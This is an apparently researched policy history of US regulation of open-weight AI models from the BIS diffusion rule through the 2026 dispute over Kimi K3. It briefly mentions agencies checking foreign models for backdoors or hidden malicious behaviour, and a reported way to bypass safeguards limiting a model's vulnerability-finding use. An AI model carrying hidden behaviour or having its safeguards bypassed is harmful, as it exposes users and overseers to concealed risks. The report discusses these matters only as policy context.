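BIS also planned to exempt closed models that were weaker than the best open one. It reasoned that nobody has much incentive to steal a closed model when a better one is free to download, so a licence requirement would burden closed developers for no benefit. This resembles NTIA's comparison with existing open models, but BIS used it to decide how to treat closed models.

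BIS would exempt a closed model if training it took fewer computing operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. The AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department would judge capability using a combination of widely used benchmarks. A company could use their findings to classify its own model, or ask BIS to classify it.

The company needs a licence only if training its closed model took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and at least as much compute as would be needed to match the best open model.

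Suppose that two companies have closed models. Model A took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and model B took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Officials first put *F* at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is not far from the 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024. Another developer then publishes a much better model, and officials raise *F* to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. (All the figures except Meta's are invented.)

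| Closed model | Training operations | Before the new open release | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Controlled | Not controlled |
| B | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Controlled | Controlled |

Before the release, *F* is below 10<sup>26</sup> and has no effect. Afterwards, A's owner can send the model's weights abroad without a licence under this rule, but B's weights still need one until an even better open model is released.

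The release also raises the limit on how much further people can train published models. That limit was 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25 percent of *F*, whichever was higher, so in the example it rises from 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

A company could therefore free its competitors' older closed models from export controls by publishing the weights of a better model. The open model did not have to be American, so a Chinese company could have done this too.

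BIS described the exemption in two ways that can conflict. Its explanation refers to closed models that are "less powerful" than the best open one, but the legal text compares numbers of operations. Suppose a developer finds a more efficient training method and publishes a model that beats both A and B after only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Under BIS's explanation, A and B should both be exempt. On a literal reading of the legal text, both stay controlled, because matching the best open model now takes only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which puts *F* below the threshold.

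### DeepSeek-R1 and the reaction in Washington

This problem became less hypothetical on January 20, 2025, the day of President Trump's inauguration, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its licence let anyone alter the model and sell products based on it. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed about as well as o1, a closed reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed in September 2024. That suggests an open model caught up in about four months, faster than any of the estimates commenters had given NTIA.

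R1 also needed far less compute than the models BIS was worried about. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, which by the company's account uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token puts V3's training at about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a thirtieth of BIS's threshold. The further training that turned V3 into R1 probably did not bring the total near the threshold. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that DeepSeek narrowed the gap between open and closed models, while Meta's Llama 4, released that April, fell short of expectations.

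R1 undermined assumptions behind the government's policy. NTIA had assumed that American open models were ahead of most foreign competitors, even closed ones. BIS had treated compute as a reasonable guide to capability, and had written a week earlier that closed developers' secret algorithms helped keep them ahead. R1 showed that a compute threshold could miss an open model close to the frontier. It did not show that compute had stopped mattering, since DeepSeek might have built a better model with more of it.

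Trump said on January 27 that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. The next day his AI adviser, David Sacks, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Howard Lutnick, at his confirmation hearing for commerce secretary on January 29, doubted that DeepSeek had acted honestly and complained that it had found ways around the chip controls. None of the three men called for limits on American open models in these remarks.

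Several agencies quickly restricted DeepSeek. In late January the Navy told its personnel not to use it for work or personal tasks, and the Pentagon began blocking access after some employees had used it. NASA barred it from agency devices and networks on January 31, and bureaus of the Commerce Department had done the same by mid-March. A general order to remove it from civilian agencies did not come until late 2026.

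The clearest security reason for these bans was that DeepSeek's app and website sent what users typed to servers in China. That reason did not apply to companies that ran the downloaded weights themselves, as Microsoft did when it began offering R1 through its own cloud service on January 29. The weights could still contain political bias or security flaws, but banning an app is a poor way to deal with those.

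The first bills in Congress varied widely in scope. In February, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. It would have given the White House budget office 60 days to write standards for removing DeepSeek's app from federal devices, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. It would not have stopped private citizens or companies from downloading R1 to their own computers.

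Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced on January 29, was much broader. It would have banned the import of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, starting 180 days after it became law. The bill was not specifically about open weights, but the plainest reading is that an American who downloaded R1 from a Chinese source would be importing Chinese AI technology. The bill relied on the penalties in export control law, which for wilful violations go up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. It is less clear how the bill would have treated copies already in the United States, or an American company's retrained version of R1.

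Hawley's bill could have affected American releases too, because it would also have banned exports of AI technology to China. That ban could have covered weights posted on a public site, and the bill had no clear exemption for published models like the one BIS had just written. A court might have read an exemption into the bill or found the ban unconstitutional, but a cautious developer would have had reason to block Chinese users or stop publishing. The bill was a poor response to the complaint that China was winning users with open models, since it could have discouraged American companies from offering alternatives. Congress had not passed either bill by the end of June.

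### The withdrawal of the rule

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders, according to the US Code note reproduced by CounselStack. Three days later he signed a replacement, printed in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Biden's order had tried to balance the benefits of AI against its risks, while the new order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write a plan, which became the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The order did not mention open weights. AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that it told officials to suspend or revise earlier actions that conflicted with the new policy.

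The diffusion rule outlasted Biden's order because BIS had issued it under export control and emergency powers laws. BIS announced the rule's rescission on May 13 in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The diplomatic complaint was about the rule's limits on how many chips most countries could buy, and neither argument concerned published weights.

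Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials to ignore the rule, and the bureau promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* notes that the bureau did not say when the replacement would come or what would be in it. The administration continued to use export controls, issuing new guidance the same day on chips that might be used to train Chinese models, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The control on weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS removed it in November 2026.

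The withdrawal changed almost nothing for developers that wanted to publish their weights, because the rule had not required them to get a licence. Closed developers gained more, since they could now send weights to many foreign customers without applying for a licence. The rule would have given open developers a small advantage, because publishing was the easiest legal way to let a company in Brazil or India run a very large model on its own computers, but it was withdrawn before any of them could use that advantage.

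### What became of NTIA's monitoring scheme

NTIA had already finished the report that Biden's order required, and Trump's revocation of the order left that report in place. But the revocation ended developers' duty to report test results, which NTIA had counted on for early warning about open models. The government could still ask companies for the information or look for another law that would let it demand the results.

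No agency appears to have published the files of indicators and thresholds that NTIA had recommended, before or after the revocation. The diffusion rule would have partly substituted for them, because officials would have had to track the most capable open model to apply the exemption for weaker closed ones. They lost that reason for tracking it when BIS stopped enforcing the rule.

In June 2025 Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, kept the AI Safety Institute but changed its emphasis and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would still test American models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, through voluntary agreements with their developers. Its duties also included assessing rival countries' AI systems, how widely people were adopting them, and whether they contained backdoors or other hidden malicious behaviour.

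## July 2025 to spring 2026, the AI Action Plan promotes American open models

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), which the president had ordered in January. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the president's AI adviser; and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser. Only about a page of the plan directly concerns open models, but FedScoop (2025) called it a strong endorsement of open-source AI. NTIA had advised Biden not to restrict open models for the time being, whereas the Trump administration wanted American developers to lead the world in them.

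### The case for open models

The AI Action Plan's section "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" argues that startups can use open models without depending on a closed developer, that businesses and agencies can keep sensitive data in-house, and that academics get the weights and training data they need for rigorous experiments. These arguments were familiar by 2025, but the plan added that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in academic research and some areas of business.

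The arguments about startups, data and research apply to any good open model from any country. A hospital that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own computers keeps its patients' records as private as it would with Meta's Llama. Only the geostrategic argument requires the model to be American, and it supports the section's main demand, for "leading open models founded on American values". The White House did not define those values or explain how a developer could make them last in weights that anyone can retrain. It did not name China in the section, though it clearly referred to rivals.

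The White House also treated "open-source and open-weight" models as one category, although an open-weight release may not include the training data. Researchers need both the data and the weights to check whether a model has memorised an exam question.

The White House wrote that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". This policy statement gave developers no legal right to publish. The word "fundamentally" leaves some room for exceptions, and the Commerce Department kept all its export control powers. But in autumn 2025, a company deciding whether to publish its weights could reasonably expect that the government would not try to stop it.

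### The recommended actions

The section ends with five recommendations.

| Recommended action | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Develop a financial market for computing power | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), OSTP and the National Science Foundation (NSF), with industry |
| Give researchers more access to companies' computing, models, data and software | The pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF runs, with technology companies |
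| Build a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run NAIRR | No agency named |
| Publish a new strategic plan for federal AI research | OSTP |
| Bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models | NTIA |

Only the task for NTIA mentions open models. The other tasks would help almost anyone who needs computing power or research funding, including academics who study closed models. The White House seems to have reasoned that startups and universities would build or improve open models if they could afford the computing power.

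The proposed market for computing power would work like the markets for oil or wheat. The White House complained that companies needing a lot of computing power must often sign long contracts with the largest cloud providers, which most academics and many startups cannot afford. In a spot market, a university lab that needed 500 chips for three weeks could rent them at that day's price from anyone with idle chips. In a forward market, the lab could agree on a price now for chips it will need next spring. This would lower the minimum purchase, but it would not necessarily make each hour of computing much cheaper, and training a frontier model would still take a very large number of hours.

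NTIA's task was much narrower than its previous one, since it now only had to help small businesses use open models.

### Chinese models, security tests and exports

Several recommendations elsewhere in the plan also affect open models. The White House told CAISI to study frontier models from China for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. It also confirmed the wider duty to assess rival countries' AI systems that CAISI had received in June. (CAISI's first results on a Chinese open model came out within months.)

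The White House did not propose to stop private companies from using Chinese models. The closest it came was a passage on data centres calling for the infrastructure behind AI, such as energy and telecommunications, to be free of adversaries' technology, including software. An official could perhaps interpret "software" to include a Chinese model that helps run a power plant, but not one that answers a retailer's customer emails. For its own purchases, the government would contract only with frontier developers whose language models were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump signed an order on this the same day, according to CSET, the Georgetown research group. A Chinese model that repeats party positions would presumably fail that standard, although the order's title, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, suggests Trump was more concerned about American models.

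CAISI and other agencies would also work with developers to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. The White House expected these tests to warn the government about foreign models too. It reasoned that because America was ahead, the dangers in its best models were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would soon have. NTIA had counted on closed models for a similar early warning about open ones. But if an American developer publishes the weights of its best model, adversaries get the same abilities immediately, before officials can act on the warning.

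The plan called for selling the whole American "stack" of chips, models, software, applications and standards to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. The Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose packages, and other agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, would help arrange the deals. Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order that week, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. A package could include an open model but did not have to.

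In the chapter on exports, the White House also said it wanted to build its alliance while "preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation and investment", an aim that is hard to reconcile with open weights. A Chinese company that downloads an American model, retrains it and sells the result is free-riding in this sense. To address the problem for chips, the White House proposed tracking where they end up and controlling more chipmaking equipment, but it did not discuss the problem for published weights.

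### What changed since the 2024 report

| Question | NTIA, July 2024 | The White House, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| May American developers publish weights? | Yes, for now | Yes, it is their decision |
| When might the government step in? | When marginal risks substantially outweigh marginal benefits | Not discussed |
| Should government tests come before publication? | Yes, for some models | Tests with developers' cooperation, with no link to publication |
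| What should officials track? | Signs of harm, and how far open models trail closed ones | Security risks in frontier models, flaws and bias in Chinese ones, and America's position in the competition |
| Why do foreign open models matter? | They could make American restrictions pointless | Other countries might adopt them as the standard |

The Action Plan hardly changed the practical advice to developers, since neither it nor NTIA's report would have stopped anyone from publishing weights in the short term. Some of the support for open models also carried over. NTIA had singled out NAIRR as a promising subsidy because NAIRR's work plan already included open-source and open-science principles. The geostrategic argument was not new either, since NTIA had also hoped that American open models would win users abroad.

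NTIA weighed that benefit against the risk that American weights could help rivals get around the controls on chips. The White House plan mentioned only the benefit. This is a bigger change than the friendlier tone, because the risk is the main reason a government worried about China might want fewer American open models. The omission would make sense if Chinese developers had become good enough to gain little from American weights, and DeepSeek-R1 was some evidence that they had. But the White House did not make that argument, and elsewhere in the plan it insisted that America was ahead.

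The White House also dropped NTIA's method. The plan does not compare open models with closed ones or with search engines, set thresholds, or list responses officials could choose from if a risk grows. The White House relied on developers' cooperation where NTIA had wanted some compulsory audits. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guide to managing AI risks. That loss may be small, because NTIA's evidence on disinformation was weak.

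The White House followed NTIA's thinking in trying to reduce risks downstream of the weights, though it did not adopt NTIA's framework. It proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify their customers, with enforcement instead of voluntary promises. Screening can stop attackers whichever model they used, including an open one with its safeguards removed. For sexual deepfakes, the best-documented harm in NTIA's report, the White House pointed to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against such images that Trump had already signed, and proposed nothing about the models used to make them.

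The new policy also had more authority behind it. According to the newsletter Interconnects, NTIA's report was far more positive about open models than Biden's executive order, but NTIA had much less ability to set the agenda. The Action Plan came from the White House and gave instructions to particular agencies.

### What the government had done by spring 2026

The largest new federal investment in open models came three weeks after the plan. On August 14, 2025, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced an award of $152 million, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from the chip company Nvidia (Ai2, 2025). The money pays for the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI) project, in which Ai2 will train models on scientific data and literature. It will also support research teams at four universities, in Washington, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico.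 The first applications include discovering new materials and predicting what proteins do.

Ai2 will publish the training data along with the weights, according to Peddie in *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program*. OMAI therefore gives researchers what the White House said they needed, which most open-weight releases do not. Kratsios said in NSF's announcement that the partnership "puts the Action Plan to work". But NSF is unlikely to have reviewed and approved a project of this size in 22 days, so the administration was probably taking credit for an award that was already in progress. NSF also used the plan's language, describing the grant as a way to produce leading open models that "enhance America's global AI dominance", although most of the work it described was ordinary scientific research.

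OMAI was producing results by spring 2026. Ai2's *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science* lists a release called MolmoPoint that March. Ai2 wrote in another post that year that the investment was "becoming operational" as new Nvidia computers came online.

OMAI's $152 million is a lot for academic research but small by industry standards. Peddie describes OMAI as a five-year effort, so its funding will average about $30 million a year, half of it from the government. Meta's planned spending on AI chips in 2024 was over 90 times NSF's contribution for all five years.

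Progress on NAIRR was slower. NSF had launched the pilot in January 2024, under Biden, to connect researchers with computing, data and models from government agencies and companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. By the autumn of 2025 it had served more than 400 research teams, with support from 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026.

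On September 2, 2025, NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) set a deadline of February 4, 2026 for full proposals, after the pilot's original end date. In spring 2026, NSF had set a budget and collected proposals but had not chosen an operator. It apparently kept the pilot going in the meantime. On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won the award, worth $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026).

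GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that the money covers operations, management and coordination, but not direct research or the purchase of infrastructure such as computers. The $7 million a year will pay for staff to match researchers with computers that other agencies and companies provide. This arrangement fits the White House's request for a "lean" organisation, but the funding is a tiny fraction of the budget proposed for NAIRR under Biden. Researchers will also depend on what the partners choose to contribute, and some partners sell closed models.

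NTIA appears to have taken no public action on its own task, which was to hold a meeting on how small businesses could adopt open models. In March, NTIA (2026) announced a listening session for industry, but the subject was AI in wireless networks. The small-business task was the only one of the five recommendations specifically about open models, and among the cheapest to carry out. There is also little evidence of progress by then on the market for computing power or on OSTP's research strategy.

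### Money, partners and misuse

The plan praises open models, but its section on them contains no budget, and only Congress can appropriate money. A House subcommittee questioned Kratsios about the plan on January 14, 2026, and the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) describes the hearing as preparation for legislation on federal AI research. The White House could also help developers without spending anything, because a company is more likely to train an expensive open model if it does not expect the government to forbid its release. The sums set aside by spring 2026 were enough to build useful research models but far too small to build models that compete at the frontier. For the United States to have the "leading" open models, private companies would have to pay for almost all of them.

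Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that open models appeal to countries worried about their sovereignty because the models offer more control than a contract with an American provider. The White House wanted to win those countries back, but mostly by selling to them. It also expected allies to copy American export controls and recommended tools such as secondary tariffs to make them comply.

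Kratsios replied to this kind of criticism at a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers in 2025, where he called the United States the prospective "global partner of choice". According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, he connected open models with sovereignty, privacy and customisation. He was right about the models themselves, because the US government cannot switch off an open model that a ministry in Kenya, for example, has already downloaded. The ministry is as independent with an American model as it would be with a Chinese one. But the export programme sells packages, and a country that buys American chips and applications along with the model will need American suppliers for replacements and updates. Chatham House's criticism is therefore stronger against the export programme than against the plan's section on open models.

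A third objection is that the White House said too little about the misuse of published weights. But Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* describes how observers had expected the plan not to even acknowledge AI risks, and were pleasantly surprised. The plan includes tests for dangerous capabilities, help for companies that run critical infrastructure, and research into how to understand and control AI systems. These measures could reduce the harm from both open and closed models.

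However, the section on open models does not mention misuse, and the plan does not connect the tests to decisions about release. Suppose CAISI finds that a new model can guide an amateur through an attack on a power company, and the developer plans to publish the weights the following week. Under NTIA's scheme, officials would have compared the result with a threshold and considered a restriction. Under the Action Plan, CAISI could warn the developer, which would then decide for itself. Many developers would probably listen, but if one did not, the government would have to improvise with export controls or some other power that the White House had not mentioned in this context.

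The administration began improvising in 2026, as AI systems became much better at hacking. By late July, Whitford and Dress (2026) judged in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's approach to security vulnerabilities had departed from the plan and was creating market uncertainty.

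## Summer 2026, the dispute over banning Chinese open models and the exemption from federal testing

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its new closed model, Mythos, was very good at finding security flaws in software, and it strictly limited the model's release. The warning sped up the administration's work on AI security, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. President Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on May 21, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from technology executives and from David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). Trump signed the order on June 2. Mitchell describes the May draft as broader than the signed order, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs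 Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical, so it is unclear how much the calls changed the order.

### The June order on voluntary testing

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about defending computer systems. For example, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, and to set up a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies could coordinate fixes for software flaws.

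The section on testing gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies would develop classified benchmarks to measure how well a model can hack, and would set a threshold. If the NSA's director decided that a model had reached it, the model would count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners.

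Trump added that nothing in that section of the order authorised a compulsory licence or clearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of a model. "Publication" would naturally include posting weights, but the order does not otherwise refer to open models. The threshold depends on what a model can do, so an open model could in principle qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form, but says it is the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

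This process suits closed models because their developers can give access first to the government, then to a few partners, then to the public, and can stop or reverse the rollout at any stage. Developers of open models can follow the same steps, but they cannot reverse the public release.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent the export control letter that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Trump had left the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so the order did not prevent this. The letter barred access even for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig says the concern was a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in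 finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for the concern.

The company and the department negotiated for 18 days. On June 26 the department let a defined group of partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. OpenAI also limited public access to its new model GPT-5.6 on June 26, after discussions with the administration. Five Democratic senators gave these dates in an August 3 letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026). They accepted that officials might have had real security concerns, but complained that customers could not predict when the government would suspend an American model. They expected some customers to hedge by adopting Chinese models. As evidence, they cited the share price of a Chinese lab on the Entity List, which had roughly doubled after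 the suspension. This is weak support, since many things can move a share price, but the general worry seems reasonable.

The letter would have had almost no effect if Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, because published weights can't be recalled. That permanence also made Chinese open models more attractive to customers who had just seen an American model become unavailable overnight.

### Kimi K3

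On July 16 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot calls the largest open-weight model in the world. At first people could use it only through Moonshot's service. The company published the weights on July 27 under terms that let anyone use, copy, modify and distribute them, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Most of the July dispute in Washington therefore took place before anyone outside Moonshot could download the weights.

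Within hours of its launch, K3 led the evaluation company Arena's closely watched ranking of how well models write code for websites. It scored 1,679 points and Fable 5 scored 1,631, according to Zhang (2026), *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If these points work like chess ratings, a lead of 48 means that K3 would win about 57% of its comparisons with Fable 5. But Moonshot admitted that K3 overall had a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. A joint British and American government test also found K3 well behind other frontier models at hacking.

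Moonshot's K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). That was expensive for a Chinese model, since Z.ai charged $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek 87 cents for V4. Moonshot already had American users. The coding company Cursor had used an earlier Kimi model to help build its coding agent, and the delivery company DoorDash gave Kimi some of its simpler work.

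K3's weights are free, but few people can run them. At one byte per parameter they take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. Morningstar quotes an estimate that running K3 well requires Nvidia equipment costing $4 million to $6 million per rack. Most users will therefore rent access from a company that hosts the model, which makes K3 easier for a government to restrict than a small model that fits on a laptop.

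### The accusations against Moonshot

In a July 22 post on X, OSTP director Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models so that the models' developers would not notice (Nusca, 2026, *Anthropic Fable, Moonshot K3, and AI’s growing ‘industrial distillation’ problem*). He also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US rules bar from sale to Chinese companies, and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

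Kratsios wrote that the government had "information" about the distillation, but press accounts of his post mention no account records, samples of copied output or other evidence that outsiders could check. The best public evidence concerned Moonshot's earlier behaviour. In February Anthropic had said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might look like ordinary heavy use. If Anthropic's figures are right, Moonshot had the means and the willingness to do it again, but they cannot show that it distilled Fable, because Anthropic did not release Fable until June.

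Moonshot also had little time to train K3 on Fable's answers. Anthropic switched Fable off on June 12, and the government did not lift its controls until June 30. Unless Moonshot had early access, it had at most about four weeks with Fable before it launched K3. It could hardly have trained a model of this size from scratch on Fable's answers in that time. But developers often finish a model by training it on a much smaller set of good answers, and four weeks might be enough for that. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used an older Kimi model to generate early data for this stage of its own model, Inkling. Distillation could therefore have improved K3, but it probably does not explain most of what K3 can do.

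OpenAI was more cautious than the White House. Its co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had distilled GPT systems, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Anthropic's Sarah Heck said that Chinese theft of American models created serious national security risks, which supported Kratsios but added no evidence about K3. Anthropic is best placed to settle the matter because it can examine its records of who used Fable.

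The claim about chips is easier to investigate. A BIS spokesperson confirmed to The Information that the bureau was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips. Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used for training. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, but that does not show how many, if any, were of a banned type. How Moonshot got access also matters, because the ban is on selling the chips to Chinese companies. Buying GB300 servers would probably have been a clearer violation than renting time on someone else's machines in Thailand.

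Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The Chinese embassy called the accusations "entirely unfounded". China's commerce ministry replied at greater length on July 27. Its statement, translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), said that the Americans had no evidence and had ignored how soon the Chinese models came out after the American ones. It also accused them of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. That accusation is weaker than it sounds, because Moonshot allows others to build on its open models, while Anthropic forbids competitors to do this with Claude.

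According to Stan (2026) in *White House*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. His view does not establish whether Nvidia's chips reached Moonshot.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Moonshot on the same day as Kratsios's post, writing that if Chinese companies' distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". But the administration avoided condemning distillation or open models in general. Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation played a "vital role" in open innovation, and that he objected to large-scale, covert distillation.

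### Options for restricting Chinese models

Some officials had wanted to act before K3 existed. In the summer of 2025, while the White House was promoting open models in its AI Action Plan, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese ones, planning to use its authority to secure domestic supply chains. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked the rules, according to an Axios report that Zhang summarises. By July 2026, some of the people most sceptical of restrictions had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and the officials most worried about national security had become more vocal. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) also mentions the 2025 plan but relies on Axios too, so the story has a single source.

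After K3's launch, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick debated what to do. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, current and former officials and industry figures told The New York Times about several options. These options would have affected American users in very different ways.

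| Option | Whom it would bind | Effect on an American company running K3 on its own computers |
|---|---|---|
| Put Moonshot on the Entity List | Anyone who supplies it with controlled US goods or technology | No direct effect |
| Sanction Moonshot | Americans who deal with it | Unclear, since the weights are a free download |
| Ban US cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers | Cloud companies | No direct effect |
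| Change procurement rules | Federal agencies, and contractors if the rules include them | None, unless it does work for the government |
| Write new Commerce rules like the 2025 drafts | American users of Chinese models, depending on the wording | Could forbid it |

Axios wrote that adding a Chinese lab to the Entity List would effectively cut off American access without a licence. That seems wrong for downloaded weights, which a listing does not cover. The cloud ban could have mattered more, because few companies can run K3 themselves. But it is unclear whether officials wanted to stop cloud companies from renting computers to Moonshot, hosting its models for American customers, or both.

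These measures also have different purposes. Sanctions would punish Moonshot for what it had allegedly done to Anthropic and deter others from copying it. They would do little for the security of a hospital that already runs K3, because a model that copied Fable's answers is not more dangerous to its users for that reason. Restrictions on use might protect the hospital from hidden flaws, but a company that gives its weights away loses no sale when an American stops running them. (Moonshot would lose customers of its paid service.)

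In a July 29 letter to Lutnick, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, asked for a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models, but did not ask him to stop other companies from using them (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2026). The Pentagon already barred its contractors from using DeepSeek. Cotton was worried because defence companies wrote military software with Cursor's tools, which relied on Kimi. He also wanted the government to support American open models, and expected the ban to create demand for them.

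### The case against a ban

On July 22 a new group called the Little Tech Association sent the administration a letter from 179 startups, arguing that blocking foreign models would "stifle competition, entrench incumbents, and function as a tax on intelligence", according to the Hürriyet Daily News. The signatories, including the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, warned that a ban would kill hundreds of startups, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. That number is hard to assess, since many startups could switch to American or French open models, though they would probably get a worse model or pay more. At the prices Fortune gives, a billion tokens of output a month would cost a startup $15,000 with K3 and $50,000 with Fable 5.

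Larger companies published their own letter two days later. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), was signed by 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that Microsoft organised the letter and that it had 235 signatories by August 2. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX did not sign at first but are listed in the August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic is not listed in either version.

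The signatories argued that open models let businesses and universities keep control of their data and build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task. They admitted that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought a ban was the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also thought that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outside researchers can find and repair more flaws in open ones. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying through distillation, but no sweeping limits on the technique itself.

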